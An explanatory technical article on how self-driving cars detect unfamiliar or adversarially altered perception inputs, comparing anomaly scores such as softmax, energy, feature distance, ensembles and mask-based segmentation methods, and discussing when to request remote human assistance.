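# Detecting unfamiliar or deceptive inputs in self-driving perception, and deciding when to ask for help

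## How a driverless car reads the road, and how its inputs can mislead it

In a driverless car, onboard hardware and software called the automated driving system (ADS) does the driving. The ADS identifies what is on the road using perception models, most of them deep neural networks trained on large collections of labelled driving data. No collection covers everything a car may meet, such as an unfamiliar animal, load or kind of weather. People can also arrange signs or lights so that a model misreads them. In either case, the model may give a wrong reading with high confidence. Engineers therefore need a way to detect unreliable inputs and a rule for what the car does next, which may include contacting a human remotely.

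Much of the vocabulary comes from SAE International's *J3016* (2021), a standard that grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (everywhere a human could drive). Driverless taxis are Level 4, which means that the automated driving system (ADS) operates only within conditions its developer has set. Within those conditions, it does all the driving and must also stop the car by itself when something goes wrong.

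### From the sensors to the planner

A driverless car's camera records an empty plastic bag in the lane ahead as a patch of pale pixels, with no direct measure of distance. Lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, returns a few points in three-dimensional space. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* that such scans are sparse and incomplete, and their density varies across the scene. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and closing speed, but thin plastic reflects those waves weakly, so the bag may hardly register.

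The perception stage turns these readings into descriptions of objects. Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman, in *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, reduce its job to working out where the car is, and what other objects are around it and where. Classification assigns a category to an object, semantic segmentation assigns one to every pixel, and object detection locates and categorises each object. For the bag, an object detector might pass on a box 40 metres ahead, half a metre high, with the label "debris" and a confidence of 0.6. Tracking then matches boxes from one moment to the next, so that the system can follow the bag as a single object and estimate its speed, which is zero unless the wind moves it.

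*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles in Public Road Traffic* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) describes a layout in which a prediction module next estimates where each object will be, then passes the objects and their predicted positions to the planner. The planner selects an action from a predefined list, such as waiting or overtaking. It works out a collision-free path for that action, then a speed profile along the path. A control module follows the path and speed profile using the steering, throttle and brake.

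The planner in a modular system like this usually works from a list of objects with positions, labels and expected movements, rather than from pixels. If the list is wrong, the car will make the wrong manoeuvre even if the planning is flawless. Labelling the bag "rock" causes a needless stop. Missing a pedestrian is far worse. Yatbaz and colleagues cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 after failing to detect and track the person correctly. Some developers instead train one network to go from sensor data to driving, which makes the boundaries between stages harder to find. Yatbaz and colleagues leave out these end-to-end systems because they review monitors that attach to a separate perception stage.

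### Why an unknown object still gets an answer

Object classifiers usually rest on what Li and colleagues call a closed-set assumption: every object the car will meet belongs to one of the classes in the training data. The arithmetic at the end of a typical network builds the assumption in. For each class k the network computes a raw score z_k, and a function called softmax converts the K scores into probabilities:

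p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

The probabilities always add up to 1, so with K classes at least one must receive 1/K or more, whatever is in front of the camera. Suppose a model has the classes car, pedestrian and cyclist, and a kangaroo appears. If the raw scores are 1, 3 and 2, softmax gives 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, and the model outputs "pedestrian, 67 per cent". If every score were ten lower, at −9, −7 and −8, as might happen with an object that matches none of the classes well, the probabilities would be the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A high probability means that one class fits better than the others on the list, but it does not show whether any of them fits.

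Object detectors can partly avoid this problem because many include a "background" class, or score each class separately and discard any box below a cutoff. But the kangaroo can then be missing from the output, and a planner treats an empty list as a clear road. Li and colleagues note both outcomes, that a model may misclassify an object that wasn't in its training data or ignore it. Adding an "unknown" class is only a limited fix, because engineers would have to fill it with examples, and the model would learn those examples with no guarantee of recognizing an object unlike all of them.

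### Misleading inputs and ambiguous scenes

An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the model's training data, so the training gives little reason to trust the model's output. The simplest kind is an unknown object. Li and colleagues use the example of a kangaroo, an animal that training data from city streets would lack.

A known object in strange conditions is a different problem, because the model's list of labels includes the right one. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. The correct label for a car is the same at night, but the car's brightness and contrast differ from those in the training images. This is called covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the relation between an input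 and its correct label, p(y|x), stays fixed. With the kangaroo, the labels themselves change, which Li and colleagues call semantic shift.

The distinction is not always clear. Li and colleagues also mention a vehicle with a large bullbar or a trailer, which is a known object with a part that is new to the model. How much this matters probably depends on what information the planner needs. The label "vehicle" is good enough for a car with a bullbar but may not be for one towing a trailer, because a planner that uses only the towing car's length could pull back into the lane too early after overtaking.

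In a semantic anomaly, every object is familiar but the combination is unusual, as when a truck carries a load of traffic lights along a motorway. The detector can label the truck and the lights correctly, but the car behind may still brake because it treats the lights as signals for its own lane. Checking the objects one at a time will not reveal this error.

A deceptive input is one that someone has deliberately arranged to make the perception model misread it. For example, an attacker might put stickers on a stop sign in a pattern computed to make a classifier label it a speed limit sign, even though a human would still recognise the stop sign. An attacker who knows how the car checks for unfamiliar inputs can also choose a pattern that passes the check, so a deceptive input need not look unfamiliar by any statistical measure.

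All of these normally have a right answer that a careful human driver would recognise immediately. An ambiguous scene supports two or more readings that call for different driving. For example, a pedestrian at the kerb may raise a hand towards the car, which could mean either "go ahead" or "wait". Even if the training data holds thousands of such gestures and the model has located the hand perfectly, the meaning is still uncertain. In the notation above, p(y|x) is itself split, and an ideal model would give each meaning a probability near 50%. More training data would not resolve the ambiguity, but watching the pedestrian for a few more seconds might.

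In an example from Shi and colleagues, an automated driving system classifies a shadow as an obstacle. This is a perception error rather than an ambiguous scene, because a human who looks at the camera image can usually recognize the shadow immediately. Outside help is therefore more likely to be worth requesting here than when the system is unsure what a pedestrian intends to do, since a remote human sees no more of the pedestrian's intentions than the car's cameras show. A low confidence value from the model does not distinguish the two cases.

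### False alarms and missed detections

Developers can attach a separate monitor to the perception model to check for signs of trouble while the car is driving. Yatbaz and colleagues call this introspection, and they write that a monitor can take as input raw sensor data, the model's intermediate results, its final output, or some mixture of these. Many monitors reduce their input to an anomaly score, a number that is higher when the input looks less familiar, and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

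Such a monitor raises a false alarm when it flags an ordinary input, and its false alarm rate is the share of ordinary inputs it flags. A missed detection occurs when the monitor fails to flag an unfamiliar or deceptive input. If an unfamiliar input makes the object detector described earlier overlook a pedestrian, the detector has made a perception error, and there is a missed detection only if the monitor also fails to flag the input.

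Neither rate directly measures danger. A false alarm that is only logged does no harm, but a car that brakes hard in response to one may cause a rear-end collision, and a car that stops may block a street. A missed detection does no harm if the model happened to be right anyway, as with the bullbar. Checks for unfamiliarity are also poorly suited to finding some errors. Hodge and colleagues describe a traffic sign that was in the training data but that the model failed to learn because of how its developers set up the training. They count this as out-of-distribution with respect to the model, which stretches the term somewhat. A monitor that compares new inputs with the training data could well fail to flag the sign.

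### Definitions from J3016

SAE International calls the real-time work of driving the "dynamic driving task". This covers steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings and responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling, but not choosing the destination. The international edition of SAE's definitions, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is marked "to be revised", so some of the wording may change.

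The **operational design domain** is the set of conditions in which developers designed an ADS to work. It can include weather, geography, time of day and features of the road or traffic. Leaving this domain is easy to confuse with meeting an out-of-distribution input. Hodge and colleagues illustrate the difference with a traffic sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's operational design domain, while a rare sign that appears in only a few training images is inside it, though the model may still not have learned that sign. Checking the car's location and the weather would not flag the rare sign. According to SAE International, brief changes, such as obscured lane lines, need not count as leaving the domain.

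A **minimal risk condition** is "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The car reaches it through what J3016 calls the fallback, the response to leaving the operational design domain or to a failure that prevents reliable driving. Depending on the failure and the surroundings, the car may stop within its current path, leave the traffic lanes first, or return to its depot. A commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) calls the term ambiguous and interprets it as where a vehicle stops and what it does while stopped. A car standing in a live traffic lane can meet the definition, so the remaining risk is not necessarily small.

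**Remote assistance** is information or advice that a distant human gives a driverless car when it meets a situation its ADS cannot manage. The ADS continues to perform the whole driving task. In *J3016*'s example, a car stops because an object looks too large to drive over, and a remote assistant sees through the car's cameras that it is an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. In **remote driving**, the distant human performs part or all of the driving task in real time, by steering, braking or accelerating, and can overrule the ADS. *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (2021) notes that remote assistance therefore places no real-time requirement on the human.

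Shi and colleagues propose distinguishing remote assistance from remote driving by where the human's input enters the car's processing, regardless of the equipment used. Input to sensing or planning is assistance, while input to the controllers or actuators is driving. On this view, a remote human could turn a steering wheel to indicate "I would go around that" and still be assisting, provided the car's software treats the movement as information about the object. Assistance is not necessarily safer than driving. Shi and colleagues warn that an assistant who marks an area as drivable may cause the ADS to disregard an object it had already detected there, and they want a human to monitor the car continuously in such cases.

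### What the car can do about an alarm

The car can respond in four ways, and it can combine them. It can drive on, which is right if the alarm was false or if the object is out-of-distribution but doesn't affect the car's path, such as a kangaroo behind a fence.

When the car is unsure about an object, it can slow down and leave a wider gap. A car covers about 14 metres a second at 50 km/h and less than 6 at 20 km/h, so slowing down gives the sensors more readings of the object before the car reaches it. *J3016* describes a related "limp-home mode", which limits speed or manoeuvring during the fallback, but a car can slow down for a doubtful object without any fallback.

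The car can stop for the bag. SAE International counts responding to objects as normal operation, so this stop seems to be ordinary driving rather than a minimal risk condition. If the automated driving system (ADS) can no longer drive reliably, or has left its operational design domain, the stop completes a fallback and the trip may be over. A driver behind will see little difference between the two kinds of stop.

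The car can also seek correction from a human or a map. A human answer takes time, and a car at 50 km/h travels almost 140 metres in ten seconds, so the car tends to slow or stop while it waits. In guidance from the industry consortium AVSC (2023), a car that meets circumstances beyond its design goes to a minimal risk condition and can request remote assistance. The human's answer can be wrong too. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by US accident investigators, describes a stopped Waymo car in Austin that sent a query about a school bus's signals and received a wrong answer.

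The car can consult a map with little delay because the map is stored on board or nearby. The map supplies a map prior, which is what the car expects from the stored map before it receives sensor data. *J3016* describes a Level 3 highway feature that needs visible lane lines and meets a short stretch where they have faded. A digital map can help the feature continue until the lines return, but if they stay hidden for longer, it prompts the human in the car to take over. The map does not help with the bag in the lane, because the bag was not there when the road was surveyed.

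## Computing how unfamiliar an input is

To decide whether to raise an alarm, a monitor computes an anomaly score, usually from the perception model's own response to the input. This takes less computation than estimating p(x), the probability density of the input under the distribution that produced the training data. That density would be the obvious score, since a scene with a very low density is rare by definition, but engineers can't write it down for camera images and would have to train a second network to estimate it. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work that found such estimates unreliable for this purpose.

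Many of these scores are "post-hoc", meaning engineers compute them from a trained model without retraining it. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) gives practical reasons for preferring them: they work with any model, don't change its accuracy on familiar inputs, and don't require examples of unfamiliar inputs.

Researchers usually test an anomaly score on a mixture of ordinary and unfamiliar images and report two figures. The first, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. The second, FPR95, is the share of unfamiliar images missed when the threshold is set so that 5% of ordinary images raise a false alarm. These misses count as false positives because researchers treat "familiar" as the positive answer. *From Pixel to Mask*, a survey of methods for road images (Zhao, Li and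 Guo, 2025), instead uses FPR95 for the false alarm rate at a threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar pixels.

### Maximum softmax probability

The oldest score in common use is one minus the model's top probability:

s(x) = 1 − max_k p_k

A classifier's top probability, the one it assigns to its most likely class, can serve as a familiarity score. It needs only the model's output and takes very little computation. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed this score in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, but also showed that the probability is a poor measure of confidence. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its top probability averaged 91%. The AUROC for telling noise from digits was still 90%, because most real digits got an even higher probability. The score can therefore be useful for comparing inputs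 even when it is far too high to take literally.

Unfamiliar inputs are harder to detect when they are closer to the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tested a model trained on newspaper text to label parts of speech. The AUROC for detecting unfamiliar text was 80% for tweets but only 61% for blog posts, which are closer in style to newspaper prose.

A long list of similar classes causes a different failure. If a model has separate classes for van, minibus and pickup, an ordinary van might get probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, while a kangaroo that faintly resembles a pedestrian and no other class might get 0.67 for "pedestrian". The van then has the higher anomaly score. Zhao and colleagues say the score does badly on large datasets because similar classes split the probability in this way.

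### Energy, and what softmax discards

Liu and colleagues proposed computing the score from the raw class scores, or logits, before softmax turns them into probabilities:

E(x) = −T · log( exp(z_1/T) + … + exp(z_K/T) )

T is a constant called the temperature, often set to 1. A higher energy means a less familiar input. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) points out that when T = 1, the energy is the negative logarithm of the softmax denominator.

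For example, a model with three classes might output the logits (4, 0, 0) for one input. The exponentials are 54.6, 1 and 1, which add up to 56.6. The top probability is 54.6/56.6 = 0.965, and the energy is −log 56.6 = −4.04. For another input, the logits might be (9, 5, 5). The exponentials are about 8,103, 148 and 148, which add up to about 8,400. The top probability is again 0.965, but the energy is −9.04.

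Each logit in the second input is 5 higher, so each exponential is e⁵ ≈ 148 times larger. That factor cancels when softmax divides, so softmax discards the overall level of the logits. The energy formula has no division, so the two energies differ by 5. A monitor with an energy threshold of −6 would flag the first input and pass the second, while no threshold on the softmax probability could separate them.

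Liu and colleagues express the same point as an identity (with T = 1):

log max_k p_k = E(x) + max_k z_k

For the two inputs, this gives −4.04 + 4 and −9.04 + 9, both −0.04. Familiar inputs tend to have a low energy and a high top logit, so adding the two cancels much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. For one familiar and one unfamiliar image from the paper's experiments, the top probabilities were 1.0 and 0.99, and the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

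It is less clear why familiar inputs should have low energy. Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of training examples because it raises the logit of the correct class. But the usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, and this is 0.036 for both (4, 0, 0) and (9, 5, 5). So the loss doesn't directly favor the second, which has lower energy. The difference may come from earlier layers. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, report that familiar images tend to produce longer feature vectors, meaning larger numbers inside the network, and these usually lead to larger logits. Because this is only a pattern that holds for many networks and datasets, Liu and colleagues' description of energy as "theoretically aligned" with the input density seems too strong.

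The tests used six sets of unfamiliar images and a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The energy score cut the average miss rate from 51% to 33%, with no retraining and almost no extra computation. For photographs of textures, however, the AUROC fell from 88.5% to 85.2%.

A simpler score, MaxLogit, uses the negative of the top logit. It gives −4 and −9 for the two inputs above, so it separates them too. Its weakness is that typical logits differ between classes. Zhao and colleagues describe a correction that subtracts each class's average top logit and divides by its standard deviation.

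### Confident errors far from the training data

A classifier can become more confident as an input gets less familiar. Suppose a toy classifier separates cars from pedestrians using a single internal feature f. Training cars cluster around f = 1 and training pedestrians around f = −1, and the last layer computes logits of 2f for "car" and −2f for "pedestrian". A typical car gets a "car" probability of 0.982. An object with f = 10, far from anything in the training data, gets logits of 20 and −20, which give a "car" probability of almost exactly 1.

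This model has learned the border between the two classes, and softmax in effect measures how far an input is from that border, not from the training examples. Energy also fails here. It drops from −2.02 for the typical car to −20 for the strange object, which makes the strange object look more familiar. Any score that uses only the logits has this problem when an input is far from the border.

### Distance in feature space

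Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, took this weakness as a reason to measure distance from the training data directly. Their score uses f(x), the list of numbers in the layer just before the output:

s(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average feature vector of the training examples in class c, and Σ is a covariance matrix, shared by all classes, that describes how the features vary around those averages. The result is a squared Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training data varies little. If two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25, moving 2 units from the average along the first gives a score of 2²/4 = 1, and moving 2 units along the second gives 2²/0.25 = 16. In the toy classifier, with a variance of 0.25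 in each cluster, the strange object at f = 10 scores 9²/0.25 = 324.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar images. At a 5% false alarm rate, maximum softmax probability caught 32% of the house numbers. The distance formula alone caught 55%, and two additions raised that to 96%. One addition changes the image slightly in the direction that most reduces its distance score, then measures the distance again. This makes the method slower because it requires an extra backward and forward pass through the network. The other combines distances from several layers, which makes the method harder to tune because the weights for each layer must be fitted on validation samples.

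The Mahalanobis formula also assumes that the features of each class follow a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution. Sun and colleagues checked this with a statistical test, and the features failed it. Their alternative makes no assumption about shape. It stores the feature vectors of the training images, scales each to length 1, and uses the distance to the k-th nearest one:

s(x) = ‖ z(x) − z_(k) ‖, where z(x) = f(x)/‖f(x)‖

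Sun and colleagues compared the scores on a classifier trained on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The unfamiliar images came from iNaturalist (plants and animals), SUN and Places (both scenes), and a collection of textures. The figures are miss rates in per cent at a 5% false alarm rate, and the times include running the classifier.

| Score | Time per image (ms) | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
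|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 7.04 | 55.0 | 70.8 | 74.0 | 68.0 | 67.0 |
| Energy | 7.04 | 55.7 | 59.3 | 64.9 | 53.7 | 58.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 35.83 | 97.0 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 55.8 | 87.4 |
| Nearest neighbour, all training images | 10.31 | 59.8 | 68.9 | 78.2 | 10.9 | 54.7 |
| Nearest neighbour, 1% of training images | 7.04 | 59.1 | 69.5 | 77.1 | 11.6 | 54.3 |

Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 55%, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the large number of classes, which makes the Gaussian assumption less plausible. The method had done much better on a smaller problem, with a CIFAR-10 classifier, where it missed only 9% of house-number images, compared with 54% for energy. However, it missed 84% of the Places images, compared with 43% for energy.

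The nearest-neighbour score led on ImageNet almost entirely because of its results on textures. The energy score did better on the scene photographs, but every method in the table missed more than half of them. Sun and colleagues cut the nearest-neighbour score's average miss rate to 38% by retraining the classifier with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space, but this isn't an option when engineers can't change the model.

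Storing 2,048 features for each of a million training images takes about 8 gigabytes at four bytes per number. The 1% sample takes about 80 megabytes and performs just as well in the table.

Scaling each feature vector to length 1 turned out to be essential. Without it, the miss rate in one of Sun and colleagues' tests was 61 percentage points higher, because familiar images have long feature vectors and so are far apart from one another. But scaling also discards the vector's length. In the toy classifier, it moves the strange object from 10 to 1, the same point as the training cars. An exact match is unlikely in real networks, which have thousands of features, but the method can still miss an input whose feature vector differs from the training data mainly in length.

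A distance formula can't detect a difference that is missing from the network's features. A classifier learns to ignore whatever doesn't help it separate its training classes. If nothing in the training data required it to tell a kangaroo's outline from a person's, the two may get nearly the same features, and both distance scores for the kangaroo will be low.

### Reconstruction error

Another family of scores uses a second network that compresses an input and rebuilds it. The anomaly score is the difference between the original x and the rebuilt version x̂:

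s(x) = ‖ x − x̂ ‖²

Engineers train this network on familiar images only, so it should rebuild a street well and a kangaroo badly. Some versions compare features instead of pixels. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey, describes recent versions that use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. One adds noise to the input, removes the noise with the diffusion model, and measures how much the result differs from the original.

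The score depends heavily on how tightly the network compresses the input. If the compression is too loose, the network can copy the kangaroo as faithfully as the street, and the score stays low. If it is too tight, the network blurs leaves and brickwork, and an ordinary tree-lined road scores high. In the diffusion version, the amount of added noise plays the same role, and Lu and colleagues note that the user can adjust it from outside the network.

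Reconstruction needs at least one extra network, and a diffusion model normally has to run many times per image, which is a heavy load for a car's onboard computer. The reconstruction network may also have different weaknesses from the perception model, so it may perfectly rebuild an image that the object detector misreads, or badly rebuild one that the detector handles well.

### Ensembles and the two kinds of uncertainty

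A model can be uncertain because it has seen too little relevant data. Researchers call this epistemic uncertainty, and more training data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the scene itself, as when a pedestrian's raised hand is ambiguous, and more data does not remove it.

A single softmax output mixes the two. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed training several networks on the same data, each with different random starting weights and a different order of examples. The ensemble's prediction is the average over its M members:

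p_E = (1/M) · (p_1 + … + p_M)

The anomaly score is the members' disagreement with that average:

D(x) = KL(p_1 ‖ p_E) + … + KL(p_M ‖ p_E)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Dividing D by M gives the average disagreement per member.

For example, in an ensemble of two, both members give "go ahead" and "wait" a probability of 0.5 each for the raised hand, so the average prediction is (0.5, 0.5) and the average disagreement is zero. For the kangaroo, one member gives "pedestrian" 0.98 and "cyclist" 0.02, and the other gives the reverse. The average prediction is again (0.5, 0.5), but the average disagreement is 0.595.

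The arithmetic separates the two kinds of uncertainty with the help of entropy, H(p) = −Σ p_k log p_k, which is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when all labels have equal shares:

H(p_E) = average of H(p_m) + average of KL(p_m ‖ p_E)

The left side is total uncertainty, which is 0.693 in both cases. For the raised hand, the split is 0.693 + 0, so all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. For the kangaroo, the split is 0.098 + 0.595, so most of the uncertainty is epistemic.

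Only disagreement among the ensemble's members indicates that an input is unfamiliar. When a familiar gesture has mixed meanings, every member learns the same split between those meanings from the training data. Where there is no training data, the members can disagree because their random starting weights have more influence on their answers. A monitor that used total entropy would raise an alarm at every ambiguous gesture, even familiar ones.

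Disagreement isolates epistemic uncertainty only if the ensemble's members disagree when they lack data, and they don't always. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained ensembles on handwritten digits and tested them on letters. The entropy of the averaged prediction on the letters rose as they added members, as it should. But agreement was highest for the letter "I", which looks like the digit 1. Networks trained on the same data can share the same mistake. In the toy classifier, every member that had learned a similar border would confidently label the strange object "car". Most of the tests measured total entropy, so they are good evidence that ensembles are less overconfident than single networks, but weaker evidence that disagreement isolates the epistemic part.

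The other drawback is that an ensemble of five networks, the default that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend, has five times the parameters of a single network and needs about five times the computation. Where memory is short, they suggest compressing the ensemble into one smaller network. An alternative called MC-dropout keeps one network and runs it several times with different parts switched off at random. This saves memory, but the repeated runs still take extra computation, and in their experiments MC-dropout gave confident predictions for some of the unfamiliar images.

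### Training on sample outliers

In outlier exposure, engineers collect images that belong to none of the model's classes and train the model to be unsure about them. The total loss for an ordinary image x with correct label y and an outlier x′ is:

L = −log p_y(x) − (λ/K) · ( log p_1(x′) + … + log p_K(x′) )

The first term is the usual classification loss. The second is smallest when the model gives the outlier equal probability for all K classes, and λ sets the weight of this second term. Any of the other scores can then be computed from the retrained model. Unlike adding an "unknown" class, this retraining keeps the same list of labels.

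Liu and colleagues replaced the second term with one that acts on energy, which *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes as directly optimising the energy gap. The new term penalises ordinary images with energy above one limit and outliers with energy below another. If the limits were −8 and −5 respectively, an outlier with an energy of −7 would add a penalty of (−5 + 7)² = 4, and an ordinary image at −9 would add none. Unlike the usual loss, this term directly pushes the overall level of the logits up or down.

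With the CIFAR-10 classifier, the average miss rate was 33% for energy without retraining, 8.5% after outlier exposure and 3.3% after its energy version. The retrained model takes no more computation to run than the original.

The outliers in that experiment came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection gathered from the web, and the test images were also everyday photographs and textures. The method may do much worse on something that resembles none of the sample outliers, which is when a car most needs help. Lu and colleagues describe attempts to avoid collecting outliers. One of these, VOS, creates artificial outliers by sampling feature vectors from the sparse edges of each class. This removes the need for outside data, but the artificial outliers are limited to what the network's features can represent.

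### Which scores hold up

Recent comparisons disagree on which score is best, and the ranking can change with how the model was trained. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning* (2026) compares scores on a bird classifier that learns its species in successive batches, or tasks. With 5 tasks, energy had a false positive rate of 59.7%, against 66.2% for maximum softmax probability. With 20 tasks, energy did worse, at 76.9% against 67.9%. A developer who regularly updates a fleet's perception model may therefore find that the better score for one version is the worse one for a later version.

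Researchers still use the older scores as baselines. *TriScore* (2026) compares a new method with 15 post-hoc alternatives, including maximum softmax probability, energy and nearest-neighbour distance, on four network designs. All 15 work on a single frozen classifier, and the paper leaves out methods that need retraining or outlier data, so the comparison does not show whether ensembles or outlier exposure would have done better.

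Combining families of methods looks like the most promising direction. Zhao and colleagues observe that some unfamiliar inputs are easier to spot in the features and others in the logits, and describe a method, ViM, that uses both. *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) combines several scores with feature truncation, which cuts off unusually large values inside the network, and reports better results than existing single methods on CIFAR and ImageNet. The method's developers reported this result themselves, but it fits the table above, where energy and nearest-neighbour distance miss different inputs. Zhao and colleagues warn that truncation can reduce accuracy on familiar inputs, and even a small drop matters in a car.

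Mahalanobis distance may be worth trying for driving, even though its performance collapsed on ImageNet. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found it effective on a driving dataset. A driving model often has a few dozen classes or fewer, which is closer to CIFAR-10's ten than to ImageNet's thousand, so Sun and colleagues' explanation for the collapse would apply less strongly.

A carmaker that buys its perception model from a supplier may see only the model's outputs. It then can't use feature distances, however accurate they are, but it can use softmax scores or, if the supplier exposes the logits, energy scores. Most of the tests used whole-image classifiers, whereas a car needs a score for each object or pixel. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) adapts the main families of post-hoc methods to object detectors by scoring each detected object separately, so an object the detector misses gets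 no score.

### A high score is not a driving error

All these numbers measure how unusual an input or the model's response to it is. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a study of runway detection for aircraft, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) call unfamiliarity at best "a rough proxy" for the model's errors. They distinguish the training distribution from the model's scope, which they define as the set of inputs on which it is accurate enough. A model can be right about an input unlike its training data, and it can also be wrong about one that closely resembles that data, such as the unlearned traffic sign that Hodge and colleagues describe.

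A high score also doesn't show whether a perception error would affect driving. Suppose a delivery van has a mirrored wrap that the model has never seen. The score is high, but the car can follow the van normally if the detector still puts a box of the right size in the right place. A score for the whole image is even less informative, since a new mural on a building can raise it when nothing on the road has changed. The formulas don't include where the object is, how fast it is moving or whether the car's path crosses it.

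For this reason, some monitors look for signs of error rather than unfamiliarity. Dario and colleagues describe one that checks an object detector's output for implausible sizes or positions, and for labels that flip or objects that vanish between frames. If a plastic bag is labelled "debris" in one frame, "rock" in the next and is missing in the third, the monitor can raise an alarm even if the training data was full of plastic bags. It would still miss a consistent error, such as a kangaroo labelled "pedestrian" in every frame.

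## Finding unknown objects in camera images and laser scans

Most of the scores above give one number for a whole image. If a chair has fallen onto the road, the planner also needs its location and how much of the lane it blocks. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that road debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes and 125 deaths a year in the United States between 2011 and 2014.

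### From a map of scores to an obstacle

A semantic segmentation network computes logits for every pixel. Engineers can therefore apply an image-level score, such as maximum softmax probability or energy, to each pixel, as Zhao and colleagues explain. This produces a score map with the same height and width as the image. A threshold converts the map into a mask of flagged pixels, and the software groups adjacent flagged pixels into regions called components.

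A component has a place in the image but no distance yet. On a flat road, a single camera can estimate the distance d from the point where the component meets the ground:

d = h · f / v

Here h is the camera's height, f is its focal length in pixels, and v is the number of pixel rows between the horizon and the bottom of the component. For a camera 1.5 metres above the road with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a component whose base is 60 rows below the horizon is 1.5 × 2,000 / 60 = 50 metres away. A one-row error changes the estimate by less than a metre at 50 metres but by more than 3 metres at 100 metres, and a dip or rise in the road adds to the error. A car with lidar can instead project the laser points into the image and use the measured distances of those that land inside the component. After tracking, the planner receives an object labelled "unknown" with a position, size and speed.

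Lidar points have three-dimensional positions, so software can group them before scoring the groups. Li and colleagues' review of 3D methods describes a 2024 detector by Seppänen and colleagues that works this way. It removes the ground, clusters the remaining points, and uses a small network to classify each cluster and filter out those whose energy scores suggest they are unfamiliar. A second network fits boxes to the clusters that pass. The detector processes 76 scans a second on an ordinary graphics card. A planner would still need the rejected clusters, because an unfamiliar cluster on the road is also an obstacle. Nekrasov and colleagues warn that the usual ground-removal methods are sensitive to their settings and miss many smaller objects.

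### Scoring pixels and scoring regions

Per-pixel scores tend to produce false alarms at edges. A pixel on the border between a car and the road contains some of each, so the network may give both classes a probability of 0.5. The softmax anomaly score is then 0.5, even though the car and the road are both familiar. Some methods correct the scores afterwards. Zhao and colleagues describe one, Standardized Max Logits, that suppresses scores near boundaries and then smooths the map.

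Distant objects make the problem worse because a larger share of their pixels lie on the edge. In a square region 100 pixels wide, 396 of the 10,000 pixels (4%) are on the outer border. In a region 8 pixels wide, 28 of the 64 pixels (44%) are. A distant car also shows little detail, so its logits may be low for every class. A per-pixel monitor can therefore flag ordinary distant cars, and smoothing the map to remove those alarms may also remove the alarm for a small box.

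Mask-based methods score whole candidate regions. Many of them build on Mask2Former, a segmentation network that proposes a set of masks and gives each one class probabilities. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, explain how a method called RbA, short for "rejected by all", uses these outputs. For each pixel and each known class k, it adds up the support from all the masks:

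q_k = p_1(k) · m_1 + … + p_N(k) · m_N

Here m_i is how strongly mask i covers the pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and p_i(k) is the probability that the mask belongs to class k. The anomaly score is −(tanh q_1 + … + tanh q_K), where tanh levels off towards 1.

Suppose each mask belongs to its class with certainty. A pixel well inside the road gets a road value of 1 and a score of −0.76. A pixel on the border between road and car gets 0.5 from each mask and a score of −0.92, so it looks more familiar than the road. If the masks give a pixel on a cardboard box only a road value of 0.1, it scores −0.10 and stands out as unfamiliar. But if the road mask spreads over the box with a value of 0.9, the score is −0.72, and the box is hard to distinguish from the road.

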